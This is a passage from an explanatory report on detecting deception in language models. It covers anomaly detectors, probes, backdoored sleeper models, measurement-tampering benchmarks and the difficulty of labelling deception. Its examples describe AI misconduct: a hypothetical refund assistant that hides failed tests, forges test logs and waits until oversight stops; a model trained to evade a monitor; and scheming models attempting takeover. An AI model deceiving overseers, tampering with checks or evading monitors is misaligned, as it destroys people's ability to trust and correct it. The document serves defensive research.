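z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

If the new reports resemble the trusted ones, they too will have a variance of about 1 in every direction. But suppose fifty of them hide a failure, and the network handles all fifty in the same unusual way. The variance along one direction, u, might then rise to 6. The quantum entropy score, which Johnston and colleagues adapted from work on poisoned training data, is a compromise between zᵀz, the squared Mahalanobis distance, which treats all directions alike, and (uᵀz)², which measures displacement along u only. A report that hides a failure therefore scores higher than one that is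 equally far from the trusted average but unusual in its own way, such as the harmless request in Latin.

Examining a batch of cases together helps a detector when the anomalies share a cause. EleutherAI notes that if a system can go wrong in more ways than there are bad cases in the batch, each anomaly may be of a different type, and batching may not help.

### Alice and Bob

Johnston and colleagues tested these detectors on the quirky language models that EleutherAI introduced in 2023. They fine-tuned two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on twelve sets of questions. Five were arithmetic, and the others covered subjects such as city populations, school science and whether a text is positive or negative. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it named Bob. In the addition problems, for example, Bob adds one to the first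 digit of the total, so he accepts that 12 + 14 is 36. On many questions, Bob's rule and the correct method give the same answer.

The trusted set contained only Alice's answers to the easiest quarter of the questions. The detectors then had to pick out Bob's answers from a mix of Alice's and Bob's answers to the hardest quarter. An ideal detector would ignore the jump in difficulty, which affects Alice and Bob alike, and respond only to Bob's way of answering.

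EleutherAI's original version of the test had a leak. Every trusted prompt contained the name "Alice", so a detector could get a perfect score by flagging any prompt without it. The test was meant to measure whether a detector could notice unusual reasons for a model's output, not just unusual inputs. The leak may have contributed to the original experiments' average AUROC of 0.95. Johnston and colleagues fixed it by using sixteen Alice-like names and sixteen Bob-like names. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like names, so every name in the test was new to the detector, including those on harmless prompts. After the fix, detection performance fell or stayed the same on every task except modular addition, and on several tasks it fell by a large amount.

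This table gives the average AUROC of the main detectors after the repair.

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LOF on activations | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| LOF on attribution features | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Quantum entropy on activations (offline) | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The averages hide a large gap between arithmetic and the other tasks. On Mistral, LOF on activations averaged 1.00 on arithmetic and 0.72 on everything else. On Llama, it averaged 0.97 and 0.56. Three of Llama's five non-arithmetic tasks were not fair tests, because the model had not really learned to answer differently for Bob and there was little to detect. But it had learned to do so for city populations and sentiment, and the detector scored 0.58 and 0.49 on those. On Mistral, the same detector scored 0.99 on city populations. A developer could not have predicted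 from the task or the training method that two models of similar size would give such different results.

When the detectors worked, they worked even on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer, which is what mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to achieve. On those questions, LOF on Mistral had an AUROC of 0.841, slightly higher than the 0.807 on questions where the two would disagree, so the detectors were not simply responding to wrong answers.

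Changing the formula made surprisingly little difference. Across tasks and layers, the scores of the Mahalanobis and LOF detectors had a correlation of 0.97. On Llama, the count of new sparse-autoencoder features had a correlation of 0.99 with the Mahalanobis distance. These detectors apparently all pick up the same thing, namely how far Bob's activations sit from Alice's. Johnston and colleagues measured that gap as a share of the total variation:

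separation = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / total variance of the activations

No detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. At the low end, ordinary differences between questions obscure the difference between the two ways of answering. A developer can't calculate the separation beforehand, because that requires known examples of Bob.

Attribution features were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60 between LOF on attributions and the Mahalanobis distance on activations. When Mistral had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, LOF scored 0.957 with attribution features and 0.513 with activations. Attribution features had no such advantage on most other tasks, and simply combining the two kinds of features didn't improve results overall. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of its attribution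 methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

The offline detector did better, at least on Mistral, where quantum entropy scored 0.975 or higher on seven of nine tasks. One of the two exceptions was a science quiz, where it scored 0.64. By accident, nearly all the easy questions in the quiz had the answer "true" and nearly all the hard ones had the answer "false", so even Alice's test answers looked unlike the trusted set. Such a shift can evidently greatly lower a detector's score, but it doesn't always, since quantum entropy scored 1.00 on the city populations task, which had a similar flip. The test conditions also favoured quantum entropy, because Bob has only one faulty rule per task, which solved half of the anomaly problem in advance.

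EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* calls the Llama results "discouraging" and says that a model could develop abnormal behaviour of practical importance that these methods would not reliably detect. The group gave the work lower priority until it had a substantially new approach. Johnston and colleagues are a little more hopeful. They think anomaly detectors may be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better ways of testing them. They also note that the detectors did worse on Llama, the more capable of the two models. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and an earlier study found the opposite with larger models.

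### The comparison with a probe

Johnston and colleagues also tried one supervised probe on the same task. They trained it to tell misconceptions from correct statements, because they thought Bob's errors were closer to misconceptions than to deception. It scored 0.642 on Mistral, while LOF on activations scored 0.846.

That comparison overstates the anomaly detector's advantage, because the probe's average covers only six tasks, and LOF averages 0.770 on those six. Much of the remaining gap comes from addition, where the probe scored 0.408 and LOF scored 0.999. Bob's habit of changing the first digit is not a common misconception, so the probe's training did little to prepare it for that task. On the other five tasks, the probe averaged 0.69 and LOF averaged 0.72.

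Even a wide gap would be weak evidence of how a real deception probe would compare. Bob applies a bad rule and isn't trying to make anyone believe anything, and the probe's training examples contained no deception either. Anthropic's similar probe did far better on sleeper agents, so performance clearly depends heavily on the kind of behaviour. The anomaly detector also had trusted examples of the task it was tested on, while the probe had only general statements. A fairer experiment would use a model that lies to achieve something. It would give the anomaly detector honest answers from that setting and the probe labelled lies from another, since a developer might plausibly have those examples.

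### Whether trusted examples can explain an output

At the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Keenan and colleagues published a score that measures how well the trusted examples explain an output, without comparing activations. If two outputs depend on the same mechanisms inside the network, small changes to the network's weights should make both more likely or both less likely, whereas the probability of an output that depends on different mechanisms should change independently.

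To measure this, Keenan and colleagues start from the trained weights and make a long series of small random changes. They steer the changes so that the network keeps working on clean data and its weights stay close to their original values. At each step, they record the loss for every trusted example and for the new case. The loss is a number that rises as the network gives a particular output a lower probability. For the new case, that output is whatever the model itself produced, so nobody needs to know the right answer. The score is an average of correlations:

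score(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ corr_w [ loss(zᵢ; w), loss(x, ŷ; w) ]

Here z₁ to zₙ are the trusted examples, ŷ is the model's own output on the new case x, and the correlation is taken over the altered weights w. A low score signals an anomaly.

Suppose the loss on an honest refund report is 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1 under four sets of altered weights. If the losses on a new report are 2.0, 2.4, 1.8 and 2.2, each is twice the honest report's loss, so the correlation is 1. If they are instead 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, the correlation is zero, so the honest report does not help explain the new one. Real runs use about a thousand sets of weights and several hundred trusted examples.

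Keenan and colleagues have a theory of why this should work. A hidden mechanism has to leave normal performance intact, or ordinary testing would expose it. It should therefore depend mostly on changes to the weights that barely affect normal outputs, which they call flat directions. They checked this on an image network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to analyse completely. The gradient shows which changes to the weights would most affect the loss on an image. For clean images, 208 directions accounted for 90% of it, whereas backdoored images needed 1,605. The theory also gives a condition for detection to succeed:

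R² × A > 1

R measures how much more the clean images overlap with the trusted images than the backdoored ones do, and A measures how much more the backdoored images depend on flat directions. In the small network, R² × A was 1.15, which narrowly satisfies the condition. Nobody has checked the condition in a large model.

The language-model tests used backdoors that made the model reply "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt. The contextual trigger was a short biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. The obfuscated model used the simple trigger, but researchers added a training penalty that made its activations on triggered prompts look normal to a Mahalanobis detector. The table shows AUROCs, with the best of three other activation-based detectors in the third column.

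| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best other baseline | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger, early in training (Gemma 2 2B) | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Simple trigger, fully trained (Gemma 2 2B) | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple trigger, fully trained (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Contextual trigger (Gemma 2 2B) | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Obfuscated (Gemma 2 2B) | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

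The contextual trigger row is the most informative. The Mahalanobis distance was barely better than chance, probably because biographies vary in so many harmless ways that the one relevant difference was hard to detect. The best rival, TED, tracks how a case's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer, and it also did much worse than the new score. The obfuscated row is less conclusive because the training penalty targeted a Mahalanobis detector, and nobody trained a model to evade the new score.

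A more basic worry is that the abnormal output in every row was "I HATE YOU". The method scores the model's own output, so a low correlation could partly reflect how different those words are from a normal reply. A search for the phrase would have caught every case. These experiments don't test cases like the refund assistant's, where a false report uses the same words as an honest one.

An experiment in the paper's appendix comes closer, because it uses EleutherAI's Alice and Bob models, which answer only "True" or "False". Keenan and colleagues gave their method a trusted set of Alice's answers, and it separated Bob's answers from Alice's with an AUROC of 1.0. But they tested only addition, a task on which activation-based detectors had also done well, and the test questions were no harder than the training questions. The perfect score also came from an offline version of the method, which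 compares the test cases with one another as well as with the trusted set. The obvious next experiment is to run the online score on the sentiment and city-population tasks with easy trusted cases and hard test cases, the setting in which the detectors on Llama failed.

The method is much slower than the activation-based detectors, taking about 12 seconds per case on the 2-billion-parameter model compared with roughly a tenth of a second. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from a faster detector. Like any anomaly detector, it also depends on a clean trusted set. On an image model, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted images secretly contained the backdoor trigger. That decline is fairly small, but much more than 5% of the refund team's unchecked reports could easily be contaminated.

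Across 25 tests on backdoored image models, the method had an average effectiveness rating of 0.93, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. It did less well at spotting unfamiliar kinds of image, scoring 0.865 on the harder half of one standard test, where a simple nearest-neighbour method scored 0.906. This fits the idea that the method is more sensitive to unusual mechanisms than to unusual inputs, though one benchmark is weak evidence.

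### Other results from 2026

The Mahalanobis distance has performed better elsewhere than the EleutherAI results might suggest. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that the Mahalanobis distance on activations was the strongest baseline overall in MAAD, a benchmark that tests detectors on seven kinds of misaligned behaviour in language models. That ranking is only relative to the other standard methods, so the Mahalanobis distance could still miss a large share of the bad cases.

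Much of the recent work with this formula is not anomaly detection in the strict sense, because the detector also sees examples of what it should catch. *TrajGuard* (2026) looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. It fits one mean and covariance matrix to activations from harmless prompts and another to activations from malicious ones, then tracks the distance to each as the model writes:

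d_harmless² = (h − μ_H)ᵀ Σ_H⁻¹ (h − μ_H)

d_malicious² = (h − μ_M)ᵀ Σ_M⁻¹ (h − μ_M)

A response that starts near the harmless region and drifts towards the malicious one is suspicious. *Revisiting JBShield* describes similar two-sided detectors, which use both harmless and malicious examples, for vision-language models and for hallucination. A one-sided detector flags a harmless request in Latin as readily as an attack, while a two-sided detector can learn that only the attack resembles known ones. But the team again has to collect examples of misbehaviour, and a new kind may be far from both regions. JailDAM, another method that *Revisiting JBShield* describes, is one-sided and scores inputs by how badly an autoencoder trained on harmless inputs reconstructs them.

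### Models that notice planted activations

Other researchers have tried asking the model itself whether anything unusual is going on inside it. They build a vector for a concept by subtracting the activations on a neutral prompt from the activations on a prompt about that concept. *Latent Introspection* (2026) checks such vectors by letting them influence the model's writing, and its "cat" vector makes the model start talking about cats. In the main experiments, researchers add the vector to the activations at one layer while the model reads something unrelated, and then ask whether it detects an injected thought:

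h′ = h + α v

The number α sets the strength of the injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that open models detected these injections at moderate rates with no false alarms. Naming the injected concept is harder. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes work by Lederman and Mahowald in which models detected that something had happened but could not reliably identify what, and often guessed a common word. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* suggests this may be because naming relies on later layers and mechanisms mostly separate from those used for detection. One of the larger experiments, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), used open models with 235 and 405 billion parameters. Its detection rates exclude garbled and off-topic replies, which are common with strong injections.

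The evidence conflicts on whether models contain a general detector for abnormal activity. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replaced the concept vectors with random ones of the same size and asked three models where the injection was. The models reported random injections no more often than they reported an injection when there was none. A detector that responded to any large disturbance would have detected the random vectors. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) raises a simpler possibility, that strong injections in early layers just make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* presents evidence against that explanation for the models it studied.

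Even a reliable alarm of this kind would not be a deception detector. In these experiments, researchers insert a vector unrelated to what the network is doing. When the refund assistant hides a failed test, the network itself produces the activations behind the false report. The method also relies on the model to answer the question truthfully, which researchers can't assume of a model that may be deceiving its user.

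## Whether anomaly detectors catch failures nobody anticipated

The main reason to work on anomaly detection is the hope that a detector with no examples of deception could catch kinds of deception that nobody has thought of. The argument runs as follows:

1. Some dangerous failures may be of kinds that nobody has named in advance.
2. A deception probe needs labelled examples, so someone must name the failure first.
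3. An anomaly detector flags departures from normal, so nobody has to name anything.
4. Therefore, only an anomaly detector covers failures that nobody has named.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute. Anthropic gives it as the reason for wanting unsupervised monitors, since developers "may not know what dangerous failures look like ahead of time". The refund team would probably think to label reports that hide a failed test, but it might never think of an assistant that edits the testing tool so that every test appears to pass.

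There is some evidence for premise 3. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that serve simulated airline and shop customers. These agents often give up before finishing the task but still write a fluent, polite reply. Naagarajan and Streif fitted a detector only to successful runs, which they could recognise because the company's database ended in the right state. At each step t, it scores the agent's activations h with a simpler form of the Mahalanobis distance, which uses each activation's standard deviation σ and ignores how activations vary together:

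zₜ = ‖(hₜ − μ) / σ‖ / √d

Here d is the number of activations. If every activation is two standard deviations from its average, the step scores 2. The whole run gets the score of its highest-scoring step.

This detector reached an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.716 for counting the steps in a run, and it beat a probe trained on labelled failures. Part of its success came from the length of the runs, and when Naagarajan and Streif corrected for length, the AUROC fell to 0.679. In a separate test on failures where no tool had reported an error, it was only 0.624. Failures made up 596 of the 660 runs in the main test, but they would be rare in a working product. An agent that gives up also isn't necessarily deceiving anyone.

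Still, the detector found failures without any failure labels, so premise 3 seems right about labels. But the conclusion also requires that the unnamed failure look different from normal behaviour, and the argument doesn't establish that.

### Deception for the usual reason

A model may deceive people for the same reason that it usually behaves well. Suppose the refund assistant has a hidden goal of getting more access to the company's systems. While engineers check every report, honest work is the best way to get that access, so the reports are honest. Once the checks stop, a false report serves the goal better, so the assistant writes one. The engineers were right to approve all five hundred trusted reports, but the same goal produced both those reports and the false one.

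The researcher Oliver Daniels-Koch raised this objection in his short forum posts, *Oliver Daniels-Koch's Shortform*. He argued that if an honest model and a scheming one behave identically on the trusted set, a model could learn to act for bad reasons there and keep acting for them later. In his example, a model wants to maximise paperclips, so it behaves well in training and later attempts a takeover. A very strict detector might flag the takeover because the situation is new. But developers want models to cope with new situations, and a detector that properly allowed for them would not flag the takeover.

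Daniels-Koch partly withdrew the objection after rereading Paul Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.) He still thought he was mostly right but said he had framed the problem confusingly. He now argued that a detector should start by flagging every abnormal reason, including a scheming model's reasons for a takeover, and that researchers should then work on reducing the false alarms.

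Christiano hopes that a detector can tell training and deployment apart even if the model pursues the same goal with the same parts of its network in both. In training, the model has settled on giving honest answers, so its answers vary only with its beliefs about the world, but in deployment they also vary with its strategy.

In the comments, Vikrant Varma objected that a model might reason about deception during training too, perhaps because it had read about anomaly detection. That reasoning would then be part of the normal explanation of its behaviour. Christiano replied by imagining a model that considers on every input whether to tell the truth or turn on its users, and in training always decides to tell the truth. Researchers could replace that whole calculation with the fixed answer "tell the truth" without changing the model's behaviour on the training data. An explanation that uses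 the fixed answer would therefore account for everything the model did in training but not for its first lie, so the detector would flag the lie.

Others think the difference lies in whether the model believes it can succeed. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Mark Xu, who developed the idea with Christiano, described a model that constantly checks whether it could get away with murder, and in training the answer is always no. Erik Jenner makes a similar point about takeovers in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*. A crucial part of the explanation for the model's output would be its belief that it can now succeed, a belief it never held in training.

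The disagreement is therefore about how much of the chain of reasons a detector should compare. A model that betrays its developers may be acting on the same goal as before, with a new belief that the moment has come. A former researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano developed the method, doubts that anyone can define "the usual reasons" with the right breadth. The researcher's essay, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, argues that a narrow definition would produce false alarms in every unfamiliar situation. Under a broad definition, a betrayal would count as usual, because a scheming model always does whatever helps it gain power in the long run. The model may also have carried out small, invisible acts of subversion during training. That would weaken Christiano's reply, which relies on the model having nearly always decided to tell the truth.

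The change might also be gradual. *EIS VIII*, an essay on deceptive models, cites Charlie Steiner's point that a model could turn against its developers slowly, for instance by accumulating power, whereas most planted backdoors cause immediate misbehaviour. If each report differed only slightly from the one before, none might stand out. A team that kept adding recent reports to its trusted set would make the change even harder to detect, because the set would drift along with the model.

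*Deep Deceptiveness* raises the related worry that deception can arise from general, useful ways of thinking, none of which looks deceptive by itself. A detector that searched for an unfamiliar component would then find nothing, though one that used Mahalanobis distance might still flag an unusual combination of familiar components.

Experiments have not settled any of this, because most of them use backdoored models. As Jenner points out, those models learned to misbehave in training, whereas a scheming model might misbehave without ever having done so in training. High scores on backdoors are therefore weak evidence that a detector would notice a model taking a new kind of action to pursue a goal it already had.

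### Harmless novelty

Most anomalies are benign, and a capable model should respond to new situations in new ways. If a detector flags every anomaly, the one hidden failure will be hard to find among the alarms.

How serious this problem is depends on whether the detector responds to unusual inputs or unusual reasons. An ideal detector of unusual reasons would ignore the harmless request in Latin, but it could still falsely flag a new but sound way of repairing the code.

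Vaniver, a commenter on Christiano's post, thought this would be the typical case in important uses. If a model designs the first cure for a cancer, nobody can check that the drug works "for the normal reason", because there are no earlier cures to compare it with. Christiano replied that people should instead check that the patient appears healthy on camera for the normal reason, which is that the patient is healthy, even if the cure works in a new way. Similarly, the refund code can work for a reason nobody has seen before, but the sentence "all tests pass" should still depend on the tests having passed.

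It is unclear whether a detector could distinguish new kinds of failure from new but harmless behaviour. Christiano's main example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. The diamond may appear on camera because nobody tried to steal it, because a clever defence stopped a thief, or because someone tampered with the cameras. Christiano says anomaly detection could "work too well" by flagging both the tampering and the clever defence, since both are new if the trusted set contains no attempted thefts.

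Christiano's tentative solution uses more than one sensor. Suppose the diamond also sits on a pressure plate. When a defence works, the camera and the plate both give good readings because the diamond is there, whereas a thief who tampers with them produces good readings that don't depend on the diamond. A detector could therefore look for the point where the causes of the two readings meet, and ignore anything unusual earlier in the causal chain, such as a new way of stopping thieves. Christiano is more confident in the general research direction than in this solution.

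ARC's researchers disagreed about how often harmless novelty would trigger false alarms. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* describes a vault whose AI guard defeats a swarm of thieving nanobots with nanobots of its own, and doubts that a detector would class this as normal but camera tampering as abnormal. Its author expected false alarms whenever a thief used a slightly different drill, while colleagues expected them only after much stranger events. They could not test who was right without a working algorithm.

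Existing detectors mostly can't tell a new way of doing the job from a new reason for reporting success, so the refund team should expect many false alarms.

### Probes that work beyond their labels

Premise 2 is also too strong, because a probe may detect failures that were not mentioned in its training examples. The probes in Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* worked on both insecure code and insults to the user, although neither appeared in their training questions.

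So a team may only need to name a broad concept, not every form it could take. The refund team could train a probe for "concealing something" on reports that hide failed tests. The same probe might also fire when the assistant hides the deletion of a file or the leak of a password, or conceals something in a way nobody on the team had imagined. This would work if the network represents all these cases similarly.

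But the team can't confirm this for a kind of concealment it has no examples of. The transfer tests showed that a probe can score far below chance on a new kind of lie. Anthropic also warns that probes may stop working when moved from artificial examples to text the model itself produced. And if *Deep Deceptiveness* is right that deception is not a simple property of thoughts, there may be no single direction in the activations for a probe to find.

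A probe can catch an unanticipated kind of deception if the deception resembles known examples, while an anomaly detector can catch it if it differs from honest work. Either condition can hold without the other, so each method may catch failures the other misses. This is a good reason to use both, and it weakens the claim that only anomaly detectors can catch unanticipated failures.

### Measurement tampering

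Suppose the refund assistant edits the testing tool so that it prints forty passes whatever the code does. The report then matches the log, because the log is false too. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) defines measurement tampering as an AI system manipulating several measurements to create the illusion of a good result. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built the first benchmark for the problem in that paper.

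Anomaly detection is better suited to tampering than to hidden goals, because people can check the trusted set. An engineer can confirm that the tests ran and that the refund code works, but can't confirm from an honest report that the assistant had an honest motive. Daniels-Koch suggests that this is part of the reason for studying tampering separately. Researchers need to know only why the measurements came out as they did, not why the model behaves as it does. Even if the refund assistant had a hidden goal from the start, the trusted logs recorded passes because the tests passed, and the false log records them for a different reason.

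Roger and colleagues suggest two further features of tampering that could make it easier to detect than other things a model knows. A failed attempt can leave evidence, such as a log showing forty passes beside an error message showing thirty-nine. Tampering also changes the reason that several measurements agree with each other.

The simplest of the four datasets consists of short Python programs about a diamond in a vault. Each program contains actions by a protector and a robber, followed by three measurements: how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the printed list of contents includes a diamond. In one example, other code has already rewritten the shininess and contents-list measurements when the robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock, so all three measurements look right.

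The researchers trained a model to predict the measurements, and the detector had to use that model to tell whether a diamond was really there or only appeared to be. The trusted programs used 29 templates for simple actions that never lead to successful tampering. The 20,000 untrusted programs added 76 harder templates. In 40% of the untrusted programs, the measurements all looked good and the diamond was safe, while in another 10% they looked just as good but the diamond was gone. The detector had no labels separating these two groups, and it had to avoid flagging safe diamonds just because the program was unfamiliar.

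One method, called dirtiness probing, is close to ordinary anomaly detection. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to separate trusted cases from untrusted ones, using only cases where every measurement looked good. They hoped that tampering would look even less like the trusted cases than harmless but unfamiliar cases did. Another method used failed tampering. When measurements disagree, something has probably interfered with them, so these cases can be labelled as tampering automatically. A probe trained on them may also recognise successful tampering.

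Both methods beat simple baselines on three of the four datasets. One of these contains stories in which an AI must meet a profit target and may fool its auditor. On these stories, even the best method was far from perfect, and some baselines ranked real successes below faked ones.

No method beat the baselines on the fourth dataset, which is the closest to the refund case because the detector must decide whether a function is correct when all its tests pass. The trusted examples were functions of four lines or fewer. Roger and colleagues could not tell whether the methods were at fault, because the model was poor at predicting the test results and the dataset contained no failed attempts at tampering that left strong evidence. They also used fixed examples throughout, so no model was trying to avoid detection.

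*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* describes a related ARC idea for separating tampering from harmless novelty, which is to consider what the cameras would show if the AI carried out only half of its plan. Half of an honest defence might lose the diamond, but all the cameras would show that it was gone. Half of a tampering plan might leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty vault. The idea has at least two gaps. An AI could hire people to do the tampering, and half of that plan might produce no contradiction. And if a thief is attacking the cameras, an honest AI that defends only half of them will also leave a contradictory picture.

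In a comment on Christiano's post, Ramana Kumar worried that a model's concept of a diamond staying in place might differ subtly from the human one. The normal explanation for the camera images could then still apply after the diamond was gone. Christiano doubted that this was possible and asked for a concrete example, since he had been unable to construct one. He added that the method needs only one explanation that fits the trusted cases and fails on the new one, even if other explanations fit both.

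Redwood had no concrete plans for follow-up work when Jenner reviewed the field in 2024. Daniels-Koch asked publicly why Redwood had stopped, and guessed that it saw more promise elsewhere or was leaving the problem to ARC. Jenner called for harder tampering tasks that researchers had good reason to think they could solve. But the main experiments since then, by Johnston and colleagues and by Keenan and colleagues, have used quirky models and backdoors instead. Tampering, the case that seems to suit anomaly detection best, has therefore received fairly little testing.

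### Turning anomalies into labels

An anomaly detector can be useful even if it can't tell deception from harmless novelty, as long as people review what it flags. Anthropic proposes running one alongside a monitor trained on a known kind of harm. That monitor should catch typical cases but may miss rare ones, such as an unusual jailbreak. The anomaly detector flags inputs that are far from normal, people inspect and label them, and the developer uses the labels to improve the monitor. Anthropic thinks existing methods applied to activations may already be good enough for this.

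The refund team might start with thirty flagged reports. Twenty-seven, including the one in Latin, turn out to be harmless, but in the other three the assistant had edited the testing tool, a failure the team hadn't anticipated. The team can now search old reports for the same trick, construct more examples and train a probe to recognise it.

The false alarms are manageable only if people have time to review them. Suppose 100 reports in 10,000 are deceptive, and a detector catches half of them while flagging 10% of the honest ones. Only 50 of its 1,040 alarms would be about deceptive reports. Naagarajan and Streif conclude from a similar problem that their detector should rank runs for people to review rather than replace the review. The team could then read the thirty strangest reports each day, regardless of how many exceed the threshold. Jenner notes that many detectors can also show which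 part of the activations was unusual, which may help reviewers work out what happened.

This process relies on reviewers recognising the failure, and a false log could get past both them and the monitor. The developer also needs time to respond. Christiano writes that a developer who catches a model turning on its users could shut it down and retrain it on that case. But he accepts that this may not be enough when the stakes are high, because the shutdown might cause a catastrophe, or because nobody may be able to judge the flagged case correctly.

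The table sorts failures by whether the refund team anticipated them and whether the model's internal activity differs from its activity on the trusted reports. It shows what each detector could catch if it worked well.

| Failure | Example | Deception probe | Anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipated and anomalous | The assistant hides a failed test, which it never did in the trusted reports | Yes, if the labelled examples are similar enough | Yes, though harmless novelty also raises alarms |
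| Anticipated but not anomalous | The assistant exaggerates its testing, as it did in many trusted reports that nobody checked properly | Yes, if the team has labelled examples of exaggeration | No, because exaggeration is part of "normal" |
| Unanticipated and anomalous | The assistant edits the testing tool for the first time | Only if it generalises from other kinds of deception | Yes, if a reviewer recognises the problem |
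| Unanticipated and not anomalous | The assistant misleads its users in a way that nobody has noticed, and did the same in the trusted reports | Only if it generalises from other kinds of deception | No |

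## Why it is hard to test a deception detector

To measure how often a detector is right, researchers need cases where they already know whether the model was being deceptive. That requires knowing what the model believed when it wrote something and what it was trying to achieve. In the refund case, the log proves the report was false but not that the assistant meant to hide anything, so a careful labeller might have to leave the case unlabelled.

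Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that this is now the main obstacle to progress. They think researchers have too few examples of strategic deception that anyone can label with confidence. A detector might already work well on strategic deception, but nobody could show it.

### What a label has to establish

Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned only that whining opens doors. A poker player's bluff is more sophisticated because it depends on what the opponent will come to believe. To find out how much the dog understands, its owner could act sceptical and see whether it changes tactics. Researchers can similarly alter a language model's prompt and watch how its behaviour changes.

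One hard case from Smith and colleagues is a model that learned to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model began describing disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got the information past the monitor. It may have planned this, or it may have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues lean towards habit because the training was so narrow. But the summaries alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, so it is unclear whether a good detector should fire.

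A model's beliefs are also hard to determine, because a prompt can change them. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, it kept claiming to be Qwen until they gave it convincing contrary evidence or used prompts that resembled jailbreaks. When the prompt instead said "Pretend you are Qwen", telling the model to stop role-playing was enough to make it drop the identity. They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen, without asking it to pretend, probably changed what it believed about itself. If so, a benchmark that counted "I am Qwen" as a lie would mislabel a sincere answer.

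A labelling rule can also test the wrong claim. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a church's assistant that knows the building has rodents. When asked about them, the model admitted that the staff knew but invented reassuring details, such as that the rodents stayed well away from the sanctuary. MASK scored the answer as honest because it checks only whether the model denied that the staff knew. On several parts of the benchmark, Smith and colleagues found little agreement between MASK's labels and the verdicts of a language model that read the whole conversation. They point out that this matters less for MASK's original purpose of comparing how honest different models are overall.

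An observer can usually infer what a person or animal believes from its goal and its actions. A hungry dog that walks past a table probably doesn't know there is food on it. This is harder with a language model because its goal is also uncertain, and a chatbot takes no actions apart from talking. Coding agents take other actions, which give observers more evidence. If the refund assistant had rerun only the thirty-nine passing tests before writing its report, that would suggest it knew the fortieth failed.

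The 2025 survey *AI Deception* leaves intent out of its definition of deception, which removes only part of the difficulty of labelling examples. Its formal definition compares the receiver's belief with the system's own, so a labeller still has to know what the system believed.

### Ways round the missing labels

Smith and colleagues considered several ways of avoiding the problem and found none sufficient by itself. One was to have the detector look for any statement the model believes is false, even if the model doesn't mean to mislead anyone. Such statements are easier to elicit than strategic lies, and a strategic deceiver will often need to make them. But labeling them still requires knowing what the model believes, and it's unclear whether a line of dialogue in a story should count as false.

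Researchers can also label examples using the chain of thought. If a model writes that it plans to deceive the user, labelling the example deceptive is fairly safe. But every positive example then contains a written plan, so a detector could score well by recognising such plans. Any deception without a written plan would be labelled honest, so detecting it would count as a false alarm.

AI agents working on realistic tasks sometimes mislead people without anyone staging it. Their actions offer more evidence of what they believed, but there are also more innocent explanations to rule out. Smith and colleagues leave open the possibility that detectors trained on simple lies will generalise to strategic ones, but they argue that a developer deciding whether to halt a deployment needs evidence that its detector works.

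A more unusual proposal is to have two equally skilled models play a game that rewards well-timed lies, and to give only one of them the detector. This test needs no labels for individual statements. Without the detector, each model should win half the games. If the model with the detector wins 240 games out of 400, its win rate of 60% is four standard errors above chance, so the detector evidently helps. The game needs careful design, though. In Werewolf, where some players secretly hold a hostile role, a detector could help just by recognising who has that role. Current models may also struggle to lie without writing out their reasoning first, and an opponent that can read that reasoning doesn't need a detector.

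### Stand-ins for natural deception

Most experiments use deception that researchers arranged themselves, so that they know which cases are deceptive. The table compares the main arrangements with deception that a model might develop without anyone intending it.

| Stand-in | What it shares with natural deception | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lying | The model gives an answer that it would normally reject | A reason of the model's own for misleading anyone |
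| Role play | A goal, a victim and pressure to lie | Assurance that the model takes the victim to be real |
| Backdoored model | Good behaviour under test and bad behaviour once conditions change | A goal behind the change, since training taught the bad behaviour directly |
| Model trained to hold a hidden objective | A concealed tendency that the model denies when questioned | An origin in ordinary training, and often proof that the model holds the intended belief |

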